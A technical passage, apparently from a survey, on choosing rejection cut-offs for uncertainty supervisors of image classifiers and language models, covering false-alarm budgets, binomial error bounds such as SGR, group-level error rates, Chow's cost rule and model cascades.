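Stocco and colleagues tested six ways of computing the score in a driving simulator, counting false alarms in windows of about three seconds. With a 5% budget in ordinary conditions, four of the six had false-alarm rates between 4.5% and 5.4%, and the other two had 2.2% and 0%. The researchers take this as confirmation that the gamma curve fits. But with a 1% budget, the rates ranged from 0% to 4.0%, and their best autoencoder had 0.2%. The curve seems to describe most of the scores better than the extreme ones, and a very small budget depends entirely on the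 extreme scores.

Four fifths of the false-alarm budget went unused here, which matters because an overly loose cut-off misses failures. The same autoencoder predicted 77% of collisions and departures from the road with the 5% budget and 56% with the 1% budget. Stocco and colleagues mention 0.1% and 0.01% as acceptable budgets for a car, but found that below 1% the supervisor raised so few alarms, true or false, that it was useless.

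There is less reason to fit a gamma curve to softmax scores. One minus the largest softmax output can't exceed 1, and in an accurate network most of these scores are just above 0. Sorting makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so it is the safer method when the validation set is large enough.

Stocco and colleagues fitted their curve to the same images they had used to train the autoencoder. This did no visible harm at 5%, but doing the same with a classifier's own uncertainty is risky. Networks are often more confident about images they were trained on, so a cut-off based on those images would reject too many correct predictions on new ones.

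### Separating ordinary inputs from known invalid ones

A third method uses examples of inputs that the system should reject. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, used it to filter artificial test images, many of which no longer showed anything recognizable. They also scored images with an autoencoder, but set the cut-off in four steps:

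1. Choose a collection of invalid images that have the same size as the ordinary ones but show entirely different things.
2. Score both collections.
3. Try a range of cut-offs between the lowest and the highest score.
4. Keep the cut-off with the highest F1.

With handwritten digits as ordinary images and clothes as invalid ones, the chosen cut-off rejected 0.3% of the digits and accepted 1.42% of the clothes. With photographed house numbers as ordinary images and the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 as invalid ones, it rejected 2.4% of the house numbers and accepted 6.19% of the CIFAR-10 images. Unlike a false-alarm budget, this method gives the builder a rate for both kinds of mistake, but the rate of accepted invalid images applies only to the kinds that the builder picked. A cut-off that separates digits from shoes may be wrong for smudged digits, and neither rate shows how it handles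 digits that the classifier misreads.

The method also fails if the invalid images score better than the ordinary ones. Dola and colleagues note that an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 can score images of house numbers as more typical than its own training images. No cut-off then separates the two. They chose image collections for which this does not happen. Weiss and Tonella's 2023 paper adds that a realistic set of invalid inputs may not exist, whereas fitting a curve needs only ordinary inputs.

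Riccio and Tonella (2022) compared the two methods with human judgement in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. They generated images with five programs and asked 220 people whether the images still showed a digit, a house number or a real object. Two people judged each image, and the comparison used only the images on which the two agreed. SelfOracle's cut-off allowed false alarms on 0.01% of ordinary images.

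| Images | SelfOracle's cut-off agreed with people | Dola and colleagues' cut-off agreed with people | Images that people called valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 83% | 67% | 96% |
| House numbers | 76% | 70% | 81% |
| ImageNet | 87% | 87% | 88% |

SelfOracle's decisions matched people's judgments at least as often on all three. The largest difference came from digits with slightly changed pixels. People recognized all 99 and SelfOracle accepted them all, but the cut-off based on clothes rejected 59. Similarly, about half of the altered house numbers scored as closer to CIFAR-10 than to house numbers.

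The last column makes SelfOracle's success less impressive. People considered most of the images valid, so a check that accepted everything would have agreed with them 96%, 81% and 88% of the time, at least as often as either method. The comparison therefore favours loose cut-offs, and 0.01% is very loose. The two autoencoders also computed their scores differently, so the methods differ in more than their cut-offs. The study does show that an unsuitable set of invalid images can make a cut-off much too strict without the builder noticing.

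Known invalid inputs are more useful for testing the cut-off than for setting it. A builder can set *t* from a false-alarm budget and then count how many shoes, blank images or other likely invalid inputs the supervisor accepts. If it accepts too many, the remedy is probably a second supervisor rather than a stricter cut-off for the first.

### How many validation examples the budget needs

Another validation set would give a slightly different *t*, even if it came from the same source. If *t* is the *k*-th highest of *n* scores and new inputs resemble the old ones, the expected false-alarm rate is:

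***k* / (*n* + 1)**

For the middle cut-off, this is 45/901, or almost exactly 5%, averaged over many possible validation sets. With a single set of this size, the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between about 3.7% and 6.5%. With a 1% budget, only nine scores lie at or above the cut-off and the range is about 0.5% to 1.7%, so the true rate could be nearly twice the budget. Halving the width of these ranges takes about four times as many examples.

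If the cut-off is simply the highest score in the validation set, the false-alarm rate depends on the amount of validation data instead of a chosen budget. This is the case *k* = 1, where the formula gives a rate of 1/(*n* + 1). A cut-off based on 900 scores would produce about 1,100 false alarms in a million ordinary cases, and one based on 9,000 scores about 110. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) examines this practice in software that looks for attacks in records of a computer's activity. In one of the paper's tests, using only part of a day's validation data raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464, although the model and its test scores were the same.

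### Counting false alarms per run

A budget per prediction can be misleading for a system that makes many predictions in a row. A car that checks ten images a second at a false-alarm rate of 1% will reject about six good predictions a minute. If it stops each time, it can hardly drive. Successive images look alike, so false alarms will tend to come in clusters, but a driver still cares about how many drives end in a needless stop rather than the share of images rejected.

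The sorting procedure can handle this with one change. For each validation run that went well, the builder takes the run's highest score. A run has a false alarm exactly when this score is at least *t*, so the builder sorts the highest scores of the *n* runs and takes the *k*-th highest as *t*. The drawback is that *n* now counts runs instead of images. With 20 runs, a 5% budget allows one false alarm, and the true rate could be far from 5%.

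*ConfGuard* (2026) shows that a cut-off can miss its false-alarm target when the two are based on different units. The paper describes a monitor for language-model agents that plan the maintenance of machines such as engines. The monitor checks one stretch of sensor data at a time and adds it to the machine's history only if it passes, so one false alarm can affect later checks. Cut-offs based on individual stretches missed the target of 5% false alarms. When the researchers based them on whole histories instead, every version of the monitor kept false alarms below 5% on both datasets.

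Robots add the difficulty that normal uncertainty changes during a task. Reaching for a cup may always produce higher scores than moving across an empty table, so a single cut-off would be too strict for one phase and too loose for the other. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a cut-off that changes over time:

***t*(*s*) = *m*(*s*) + *w*(*s*)**

Here *m*(*s*) is the average score of successful runs at step *s*, and *w*(*s*) is a margin that depends on how much the scores vary at that step. The margins are wide enough to keep the share of successful runs with at least one false alarm within a chosen budget, if new runs come from the same conditions as the earlier ones.

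Steps are harder to match between runs of different lengths. *ReAP* (2026), which describes another robot monitor, tries three solutions: using the time since the start, using the fraction of the task completed, or dividing the task into a few stages with one cut-off each. The monitor has one score for failures already happening and another for failures about to happen, and it raises an alarm if either score reaches its cut-off. The researchers calibrate the two scores separately, so false alarms from both can add up. A builder who wants a total false-alarm rate of at most 5% could give each score a budget of 2.5%, or count the runs in which either score raises a false alarm and adjust both cut-offs together.

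## Setting the cut-off to guarantee an error rate

A false-alarm budget limits how many correct predictions the supervisor rejects, but not how many of the accepted predictions are wrong. In the 1,000-image example, 2.8% of the predictions the supervisor accepts at the middle cut-off are wrong. If the model made 900 errors instead of 100, with the same 900 correct predictions, and the supervisor still missed a quarter of the errors, 20.8% of the accepted predictions would be wrong. The false-alarm rate would still be 5%.

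Some builders have to limit the error rate among accepted predictions, for example because a contract allows at most 3% wrong labels. To do this, they have to count both the errors and the correct predictions in the validation set, and allow for chance variation in the counts.

### Why the validation error rate is too optimistic

Choosing the loosest cut-off whose error rate on the validation set meets the target does not guarantee that its true error rate does. With a 3% target, the middle cut-off passes, since 25 errors among 880 accepted predictions is 2.8%. But if its true error rate were 3.5%, there would still be 25 errors or fewer in about one validation set in six. Comparing many cut-offs adds to the risk, because any of them may look better than it is by chance, and picking the loosest one that passes favours those that do.

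*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) tested this method on two language models and two sets of questions, one of them medical. Lin and Dong set a target error rate of 15% and randomly split the data into validation and test sets 100 times. The error rate among accepted test answers exceeded 15% in 61% to 72% of the splits, depending on the model and the questions. When they instead required an upper bound on the error rate to meet the target, it exceeded 15% in only 1% to 3% of the splits, but the system accepted fewer answers, 35% to 55%, down from 56% to 67%.

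### An exact upper bound

The bound is simplest for a single cut-off that the builder fixed before looking at the validation labels. Let *m* be the number of validation predictions that the cut-off accepts and *e* the number of these that are wrong. Let *δ* be the probability of failure that the builder permits, such as 5%. The upper bound *B* is the solution of:

**Σ C(*m*, *j*) × *B*ʲ × (1 − *B*)ᵐ⁻ʲ = *δ*, summed over *j* = 0, 1, …, *e***

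C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* predictions out of *m*. Each term is the probability of exactly *j* errors if every accepted prediction is wrong with probability *B*, so the sum is the probability of *e* errors or fewer. If the true error rate were above *B*, *e* errors or fewer would occur less than 5% of the time. *B* is called the Clopper–Pearson bound, and standard software computes it as the 1 − *δ* quantile of a beta distribution with parameters *e* + 1 and *m* − *e*.

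If none of the *m* accepted validation predictions is wrong, the equation reduces to (1 − *B*)ᵐ = *δ*. For *δ* = 5%, *B* is about 3/*m*. So if a cut-off accepts 300 validation predictions without an error, the result supports a claim that the error rate is at most 1%, rather than zero.

A simpler formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/*δ*) / (2*m*)) to the observed error rate. It is valid but much looser when errors are rare, because the added term doesn't depend on how many errors occurred. It gives 7.0% for 25 errors in 880, compared with 3.9% for the exact bound.

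### The SGR algorithm

A builder rarely knows in advance which cut-off to test. Geifman and El-Yaniv solve this with an algorithm called *selection with guaranteed risk*, or SGR:

1. Choose a target error rate *r* and a failure probability *δ*, and sort the *N* validation predictions by confidence.
2. Set the cut-off so that the supervisor accepts the more confident half, and count *m* and *e*.
3. Solve the binomial equation for *B* with *δ*/*k* in place of *δ*, where *k* is log₂ *N* rounded up.
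4. If *B* is below *r*, move to a looser cut-off, halfway through the range that remains. Otherwise move to a stricter one in the same way.
5. Repeat until the search has tried *k* cut-offs.

With 1,000 images, *k* is 10. The search first accepts 500 predictions, then 750 if the bound met the target or 250 if it didn't, and so on. Dividing *δ* accounts for the repeated attempts. If each of ten bounds fails with a probability of 0.5%, the probability that any of them fails is at most 5%, so the builder can rely on whichever bound the search ends with.

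| Cut-off | Wrong / accepted | Observed error rate | Bound, one cut-off fixed in advance | Bound, ten cut-offs tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 60 / 950 | 6.3% | 7.8% | 8.6% |
| Middle | 25 / 880 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| Strict | 5 / 725 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

The middle cut-off therefore works for a 5% error target but not a 3% one. Trying ten cut-offs instead of one raises the bound on its error rate by only 0.7 percentage points.

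In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on image classifiers with a failure probability of 0.1%. They used about 5,000 labelled images to set the cut-off for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and about 25,000 for ImageNet, then used the same number to check it.

| Collection and network | Target | Test error rate | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 0.9% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 5% | 4.9% | 96.0% |
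| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 1.9% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 5% | 4.1% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2% | 1.6% | 25.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5% | 4.7% | 48.8% |

The test error rate stayed below the bound in all 38 tests. These networks are old, and a more accurate network would accept more predictions at the same target error rate.

### Weaknesses of the halving search

SGR can reject almost all of a model's correct predictions when the validation set is small. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a language model that solved over 99% of a standard set of programming problems. With a target error rate of 5%, a 20% allowed chance of exceeding it and 100 labelled solutions, SGR accepted only 1% of the model's solutions.

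The halving probably explains this. The first cut-off accepts 50 solutions, and even with no errors among them the bound is 6.9%. The search therefore tries stricter cut-offs, which accept fewer solutions and so give higher bounds, until it accepts only one. It never tries accepting all 100, which would have given a bound of 3.5% if there were no errors.

The published algorithm returns the last cut-off it tried, with its bound, even if that bound exceeds the target error rate. A builder should keep the loosest cut-off whose bound met the target, and accept no predictions if none did.

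Testing a short list of cut-offs fixed in advance avoids the wrong turn and removes an assumption. Geifman and El-Yaniv divide *δ* as if the cut-offs were known beforehand, although their search uses the labels to choose each one after the first. This does no harm if the true error rate rises steadily as the cut-off loosens, but a fixed list is safe even if it doesn't.

### The confidence-interval rule for language models

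Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, fix a list of *K* cut-offs, compute the bound for each with *δ*/*K*, and choose the loosest cut-off whose bound meets the target. The method needs only an uncertainty score and a label for whether each validation answer is acceptable, so it also works for free-text answers.

They tested seven language models on two sets of questions, with 100 random splits of each. The uncertainty score measured how much ten sampled answers differed in meaning. The table gives results for a 5% target on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, using the exact bound. The last two columns are averages over the splits in which at least one cut-off passed.

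| Model | Error rate without supervisor | Splits with no passing cut-off | Error rate among accepted answers | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 0 | 4.4% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 0 | 4.3% | 57% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 0 | 4.1% | 39% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 86 | 5.5% | 4% |

Vicuna's average of 5.5% is above the target. A validation set that passes a test which 86 others fail probably makes the model look better than it is. The guarantee limits how often the procedure produces a bad cut-off across all runs, including those that produce no cut-off, so it gives less assurance to a builder whose model only just passed.

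The choice of bound strongly affected whether a cut-off could be found. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Hoeffding's formula gave no cut-off for a 5% error target in any of the 100 splits for six of the seven models. The exact bound gave one in every split for four models and in most splits for two others.

The experiments do not quite follow the theorem, because Dong and Shinnou tested every validation score as a cut-off without dividing *δ*. They cited fixed-sequence testing, which allows the full *δ* for each test only if the builder tests the cut-offs in a fixed order, such as from strict to loose, and stops at the first failure. Their algorithm continues after failures. A builder who wants the guarantee should stop at the first failure, and should start with a cut-off that accepts enough examples to have a chance of passing.

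### Guarantees that hold only on average

SGR limits the chance of choosing a cut-off that gives too high an error rate. A weaker guarantee limits the error rate averaged over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the choice of validation set. It lets the system accept more predictions, because a high error rate from one validation set can be offset by a low error rate from another.

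Huang and colleagues designed a method of this kind for labelling data automatically. The builder has *N* labelled examples, of which the model gets *w* wrong, and a batch of *M* new ones. Suppose a cut-off accepts *j* of the new examples and a share *q* of the *w* known mistakes. Leaving aside a small correction to *q*, the method chooses the loosest cut-off for which:

***q* × *M* × (*w* + 1) / (*N* + 1) ≤ *r* × *j***

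The left side estimates how many wrong labels the cut-off would accept in the batch, and the right side is the number the target allows. The middle cut-off accepts 25 of 100 known mistakes, so *q* is about 0.25. If this cut-off accepts 8,800 of 10,000 new images, the estimate is 252 wrong labels. A 3% target allows 264, so the cut-off passes, although its SGR bound of 4.6% is well above 3%.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods with 1,000 labelled examples and a 10% target, repeating each test 1,000 times. SGR had a failure probability of 20%. MedMCQA is a collection of multiple-choice medical questions, and MMLU is a similar collection covering many academic subjects.

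| Data and model | Error rate without supervisor | SGR: error rate | SGR: acceptance rate | Huang and colleagues: error rate | Huang and colleagues: acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 26.7% | 7.5% | 58% | 9.8% | 65% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 40.4% | 4.9% | 15% | 9.8% | 30% |
| MedMCQA, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 4.6% | 16% | 9.9% | 38% |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-70B | 18.2% | 7.7% | 73% | 10.0% | 80% |

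The higher acceptance rates come with a risk for anyone who runs the method only once. With Qwen3-32B on MMLU, the error rate exceeded 10% in almost half of runs. With 1,000 labelled examples the excess was usually small, and only one run in ten had an error rate above 11.4%. That figure rose to 13.9% with 100 examples and 21.4% with 10.

The method suits a company that labels many batches and cares about their overall quality, but not a car, which has to decide about each image as it arrives rather than wait for a batch.

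Average guarantees for a single fixed cut-off are harder to obtain. Loosening the cut-off can only reduce false alarms, but it can move the error rate among accepted predictions either way, depending on whether the newly accepted ones are right. One added example can therefore make a selection rule jump to a distant cut-off. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, measures this instability by *K*, the largest number of places in the sorted list that the chosen cut-off moves when one example is removed. If the builder picks the loosest cut-off that meets the target *r* on *N* examples, and *b* is the acceptance rate, the average error rate is at most:

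***r* + 2 × max(*r*, 1 − *r*) × E[*K*] / ((*N* + 1) × *b*)**

where E[*K*] is the average of *K*. With a 5% target, 999 examples, an average *K* of 10 and an acceptance rate of 80%, the limit is 7.4%. Angelopoulos states it without dividing by *b*, but Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, point out that the underlying inequality alone supports only the version with the division. They add that estimating *K* by resampling, as Angelopoulos suggests, has no general guarantee for a limited number of examples.

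The same paper disproves the guarantee of another recent rule, LEC, which chooses the loosest cut-off for which *e* + 1 ≤ *r* × *m*. The added 1 is an imaginary error that serves as a safety margin. Wang and colleagues constructed a case with 25 validation examples in which LEC's exact average error rate is 20.8%, above the 20% target it was supposed to guarantee. In Lin and Dong's tests, LEC's average error rate was just under the 15% target, but the error rate exceeded the target in 18% to 27% of individual splits.

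Lin and Dong propose a more cautious variant, which accepts a cut-off only if every stricter one also passes. But at a 15% target, their formula as printed would always reject every prediction. It requires a safety margin of 0.85/(*N* + 1) even for the strictest cut-off, which accepts one prediction and can contribute at most 0.15/*N*. Their reported acceptance rates of 43% to 62% must therefore come from a different version of the formula.

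Wang and colleagues propose certifying a strict cut-off on separate labelled data, then loosening it by a limited number of validation examples. For one model on CommonsenseQA with a 20% target, this raised acceptance from 67% to 78%, with an error rate of 7.8%. But methods that test the final cut-off directly, such as SGR and Dong and Shinnou's rule, accepted more predictions in 51 of 60 comparisons. For most builders, the exact binomial bound on a fixed list of cut-offs is the better choice, and is easier to explain to an auditor.

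### How many labelled examples a guarantee takes

The number of examples needed depends mostly on how far the true error rate is below the target. The table shows how many accepted validation predictions it takes for the exact bound to support a 1% target with 95% confidence, for one cut-off fixed in advance.

| Observed error rate | Accepted predictions needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 299 |
| 0.5% | about 1,200 |
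| 0.8% | about 7,000 |

A 0.1% target takes about ten times as many labelled examples when the error rates are one tenth of these. Rejected predictions don't count towards that number, so a supervisor that accepts half its inputs needs twice as many labelled examples as one that accepts them all. Choosing a slightly stricter cut-off is often cheaper than collecting thousands more labels to confirm one that only just meets the target.

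### A guarantee that accepts almost nothing

All of these guarantees can hold even when the supervisor accepts too few predictions to be useful. With a target error rate of 20% on TriviaQA, Wang and colleagues' method met its guarantee but accepted only 0.4% of one small model's answers, and a stricter version accepted none.

All these guarantees also assume that future inputs resemble the validation set. When Huang and colleagues changed the brightness of the test images, for example, the error rate was nearly 12%, above the 10% target.

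### Groups with higher error rates

The error rate over all accepted predictions can be low even when the rate in a small group is much higher. Suppose that, of the 880 images the middle cut-off accepts, 800 show signs by day, with 13 errors, and 80 show signs at night, with 12 errors. The overall error rate is still 2.8%, but it is 1.6% by day and 15% at night.

Rejecting uncertain predictions can widen an accuracy gap between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) calls this an "insidious failure mode", because average accuracy usually improves and the supervisor seems to work well. Accuracy can even fall in the group where it was already lowest. This happens when the model is more confident in its mistakes on that group than in its correct predictions, so the supervisor tends to reject the correct ones. The paper found that rejection can still work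 well if the model is equally accurate on all groups beforehand.

Groups can also differ in how often the system accepts predictions about them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty is often concentrated in groups with little training data. If a human decides when the system rejects a prediction, people in those groups are more likely to get a decision made without the model rather than one informed by it. Whether that is worse for them depends on how good the human decisions are.

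The direct remedy for unequal error rates is to set a separate cut-off for each group. With a 10% target on MMLU, Huang and colleagues' method met the target overall but exceeded it on questions about machine learning. When they applied the method separately to each of three subjects, all three met the target. Separate cut-offs require knowing each input's group while the system runs and having enough labelled examples in every group. With only 80 accepted night images, the upper bound on the error rate is 3.7% even if all 80 predictions are correct, so the builder could not guarantee 3%.

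Using a separate cut-off for each group makes acceptance rates less equal. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), which holds every group to the same error limit, warns that a group with a persistently high error rate will always get fewer answers. It recommends monitoring acceptance rates by group as well as error rates.

*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) tests models that classify images, including images whose backgrounds don't match their subjects. It reports the highest error rate of any group and how far the lowest group acceptance rate falls below the overall rate. The second figure is needed because a group can have a low error rate only because the system rejected most of its difficult cases. The paper gives no error rate for groups with fewer than 25 accepted images, and gives a 95% interval for the others.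 For the 12 errors in 80 night images, the interval runs from 8.8% to 24.4%, so even its lower end is about three times the overall error rate.

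## Setting the cut-off from the costs of errors and fallbacks

A hospital needs a basis for choosing whether to allow at most 3% wrong labels or at most 0.3%, because the stricter target would send many more images to its doctors. If the builder can estimate the costs of an error and a rejection, those two figures determine the cut-off.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that using a wrong prediction costs *E*, rejecting a prediction costs *R*, and using a right one costs nothing. If a prediction is wrong with probability *p*, accepting it costs *p* × *E* on average, while rejecting it costs *R*. Accepting is therefore cheaper exactly when:

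***p* < *R*/*E***

Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), is to accept a prediction when its probability of error is below the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs 20 times as much as a rejection, the cut-off is 5%. Only the ratio matters, so the builder can measure both costs in money, minutes or any other unit.

If the cost of a rejection (*R*) is at least half the cost of an error (*E*), a two-class classifier should never reject, because the more likely class is wrong at most half the time. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore advise keeping *R* below *E*/2.

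Some errors cost more than others. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give a version of the rule that allows for this. It replaces *p* × *E* with the expected cost of the predicted label *h*:

***r* = Σ *P*(*y*) × *L*(*y*, *h*), summed over all classes *y***

Let *P*(*y*) be the probability that the right label is *y*, and *L*(*y*, *h*) the cost of predicting *h* when the right label is *y*. The system accepts a prediction if its expected cost, *r* = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *P*(*y*)*L*(*y*, *h*), is less than the cost of a rejection, *R*. Suppose that misreading a stop sign costs 80, any other misreading costs 5, and a rejection costs 2. A sign is "speed limit 50" with probability 0.95. If the other 0.05 belongs to "speed limit 60", the expected cost of predicting "speed limit 50" is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, and the system should accept. If it belongs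 to "stop", the expected cost is 0.05 × 80 = 4, and the system should reject, although the largest probability is 0.95 in both cases.

Franc and colleagues also prove that the best supervisor follows the same kind of rule whether the problem specifies fixed costs, a limit on the error rate, or a minimum acceptance rate. It accepts a prediction when the prediction's expected cost is below some cut-off. A cut-off chosen for another reason therefore implies a ratio between the cost of an error and the cost of a rejection. A builder who accepts predictions with up to a 10% chance of error is treating an error as ten times as costly as a rejection.

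When the two costs are hard to compare, as with injuries and minutes of a doctor's time, the builder can start from an error target, work out the cost ratio it implies, and ask whether preventing one error is worth, say, ten extra reviews.

### Why the rule needs calibrated probabilities

Chow's rule compares the uncertainty scores with a fixed number, so they have to be true probabilities of error, whereas the false-alarm budget only required them to be in the right order. Suppose an error is as bad as 20 rejections, and a network gives each prediction in a group an uncertainty score of 0.02, although 8% of them are wrong. The rule accepts them because 0.02 is below the cut-off of 1/20 = 0.05. Accepting each one is on average as bad as 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 rejections, so it would have been better to reject them.

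Miscalibration does no harm if the estimated probability falls on the same side of the cut-off as the true one. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a cost ratio of 0.2, where the system accepts a prediction whether its probability of being right is 0.88 or 0.96. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the same costs to the review of AI answers and also finds that wrong probabilities add cost only when they change the action taken. A builder should therefore check calibration mainly where the estimated chance of error is near *R*/*E*. When errors are expensive, those are very confident predictions, among which the validation set contains few errors.

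Hendrickx and colleagues advise against using Chow's rule with estimated probabilities. They prefer Tortorella's method, which combines the costs with error rates observed on data. The two methods give the same result when the probabilities are exact.

### Counting costs on validation data

The simplest way to use observed errors is to add up what each cut-off would have cost on the validation set:

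**total cost = *E* × missed errors + *R* × rejected predictions**

The table does this for the 1,000-image example, with *R* = 1 and four values of *E*.

| Cut-off | Missed errors | Rejected | *E* = 1.5 | *E* = 5 | *E* = 20 | *E* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 100 | 0 | 150 | 500 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Loose | 60 | 50 | 140 | 350 | 1,250 | 12,050 |
| Middle | 25 | 120 | 158 | 245 | 620 | 5,120 |
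| Strict | 5 | 275 | 283 | 300 | 375 | 1,275 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When an error costs less than 1.25 times as much as a rejection, the supervisor costs more than it saves. The middle cut-off has the lowest cost when the ratio is between 2 and 7.75, and the strict cut-off has the lowest cost between 7.75 and 145. Above 145, the model is not worth using, because even the strict cut-off lets through one error in every 145 accepted predictions.

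These limits come from the predictions between two cut-offs. Moving from the middle cut-off to the strict one rejects 155 more predictions, of which 20 are wrong, so the move is worthwhile if an error is more than 7.75 times as bad as a rejection. This is Chow's rule again, with the observed error rate among these 155 predictions, 12.9%, in place of an estimated probability. The 2.8% error rate among all predictions accepted at the middle cut-off is the wrong figure for this decision because most of those predictions are far from the cut-off.

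Because the estimate rests on only 20 errors, the true error rate between the two cut-offs could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 19%, which puts the limit between about 5 and 12 instead of exactly 7.75. Choosing the wrong cut-off near the limit matters little, because the two cost almost the same there.

A change in how often the model is wrong matters more. If it made 900 errors for every 900 right predictions, and each cut-off still caught the same share of errors, the strict cut-off would come to have the lowest total cost at a cost ratio of 1.75. A cut-off set from a false-alarm budget doesn't depend on the number of errors, so a builder who sets the cut-off from costs has more reason to recount the errors after release.

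The builder can also count costs separately for each predicted class and give each class its own cut-off. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that a single cut-off is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and reports better results on satellite and aerial images with one cut-off per class. Separate cut-offs also suit a traffic-sign classifier that confuses stop signs with speed limits, because one of these errors is much worse than the other. As with separate cut-offs for groups, each class needs enough labelled examples.

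### Including the fallback's mistakes

So far *R* has been a fixed price, as if the fallback always gave the right answer. Suppose instead that running the fallback costs *c* and that it is wrong on a given input with probability *q*. A rejection then costs *c* + *q* × *E*, and accepting is cheaper when:

***p* < *c*/*E* + *q***

If an error costs as much as 20 reviews and the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, the system should accept predictions with up to a 10% chance of error. The limit would be 5% if the reviewer were always right.

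This can reverse the choice of cut-off. Suppose a doctor gets 10% of the rejected images wrong in the 1,000-image example. With the middle cut-off, the system misses 25 errors and the doctor makes 12, for a total of 37. With the strict cut-off, the system misses 5 and the doctor makes about 27.5, for a total of 32.5. The strict cut-off now prevents only 4.5 more errors than the middle one and requires 155 more reviews, so it is better only if preventing one error is worth more than about 34 reviews. If the doctor were wrong on 13% of the images or more, the strict cut-off would increase the number of errors.

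The builder has to measure *q* on rejected inputs. A doctor who is right about 98% of all scans may do much worse on the blurred and ambiguous ones that a supervisor forwards.

### A second model as the fallback

When the fallback is another model, its reliability can vary greatly from input to input. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for this case. Let *a* be the probability that the first model is right about an input, *b* the probability that the second is, and *c* the cost of asking the second, measured so that an error costs 1. Keeping the first answer costs 1 − *a* on average, and asking the second model costs 1 − *b* + *c*. The system should therefore pass the input on when:

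***b* − *a* > *c***

Asking is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of being right by more than the cost of asking. A confidence cut-off depends only on *a*, so it can lead to the wrong choice. The table gives an example with *c* = 0.1.

| Input | First model right | Second model right | Gain | Optimal rule | Confidence cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 | Pass on | Keep |
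| B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Keep | Pass on |

The optimal rule has an expected cost of 0.15 on A and 0.60 on B, or 0.75 in total. The confidence cut-off has expected costs of 0.40 and 0.65, or 1.05 in total. No confidence cut-off can match the optimal rule, because the first model is less confident on B than on A, so any cut-off that defers on A also defers on B. The best cut-off defers on both, for a total of 0.80.

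Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a confidence cut-off is optimal if ranking inputs by *a*, the first model's probability of being right, gives the same order as ranking them by *a* − *b*, where *b* is the second model's probability of being right. The simplest case is when the second model is equally reliable on every input. If the second model is always right, the cut-off becomes Chow's rule.

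They also identify three situations in which the two orders can differ:

- **A specialist second model** is excellent on some inputs and poor on the rest, so the first model's doubts may concern inputs that the second handles even worse.
- **Noisy labels** make some inputs unpredictable for both models, and passing these on wastes money.
- **Shifted inputs** can make the first model's confidence misleading, and the two models may cope with the change differently.

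The system can't apply the optimal rule directly, because that would require running the second model on every input to measure that model's confidence. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead train a small network that receives only the first model's class probabilities and estimates how much the second model would help. They train it on validation examples that both models have been run on. One version learns to predict the difference between the two models' results, which is 1 if only the second is right, −1 if only the first is, and 0 otherwise.

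One test of the specialist case paired a small ImageNet classifier with a larger one trained on all the dog images and a varying share of the others. When the larger model had seen all the images, the plain confidence cut-off was about as good as the trained networks. When it had seen few non-dog images, the trained networks gave higher accuracy for the same number of calls, especially when the system sent it few inputs.

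In the noisy-label experiment, the training images for 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 had random labels. The confidence cut-off tended to pass images from these classes to a second model that did equally badly. The networks trained to decide when to pass images on learned to keep them with the first model, and achieved higher accuracy over a wide range of rates of calling the second. In the shifted-input experiment, both models were trained on 500 images of each common class and 50 of each rare one, then tested on equal numbers of each. The larger model did better on the rare classes, and the trained networks learned to send it those images. Without noise or shift, training a separate network to make the decision brought little or no benefit.

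The trained component can also fail. In one test, the second model had been trained on 8% of the non-dog images, which made its strengths harder to predict. The small network then fitted its training data closely but did poorly on new images, even though its two hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units.

A confidence cut-off is a sensible default when the second model is a larger version of the first. Before training anything, a builder can run both models on the validation set and compare their accuracy at each level of the first model's confidence. If the second model's advantage grows steadily as that confidence falls, training a component to choose between the models will probably help little.

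### BiSupervised, a system with two cut-offs

BiSupervised is the 2023 system in which Weiss and Tonella put a small local model in front of a paid remote one. Each model has a supervisor with its own cut-off, here for confidence:

1. The device shrinks the input if necessary, for example to a small greyscale image.
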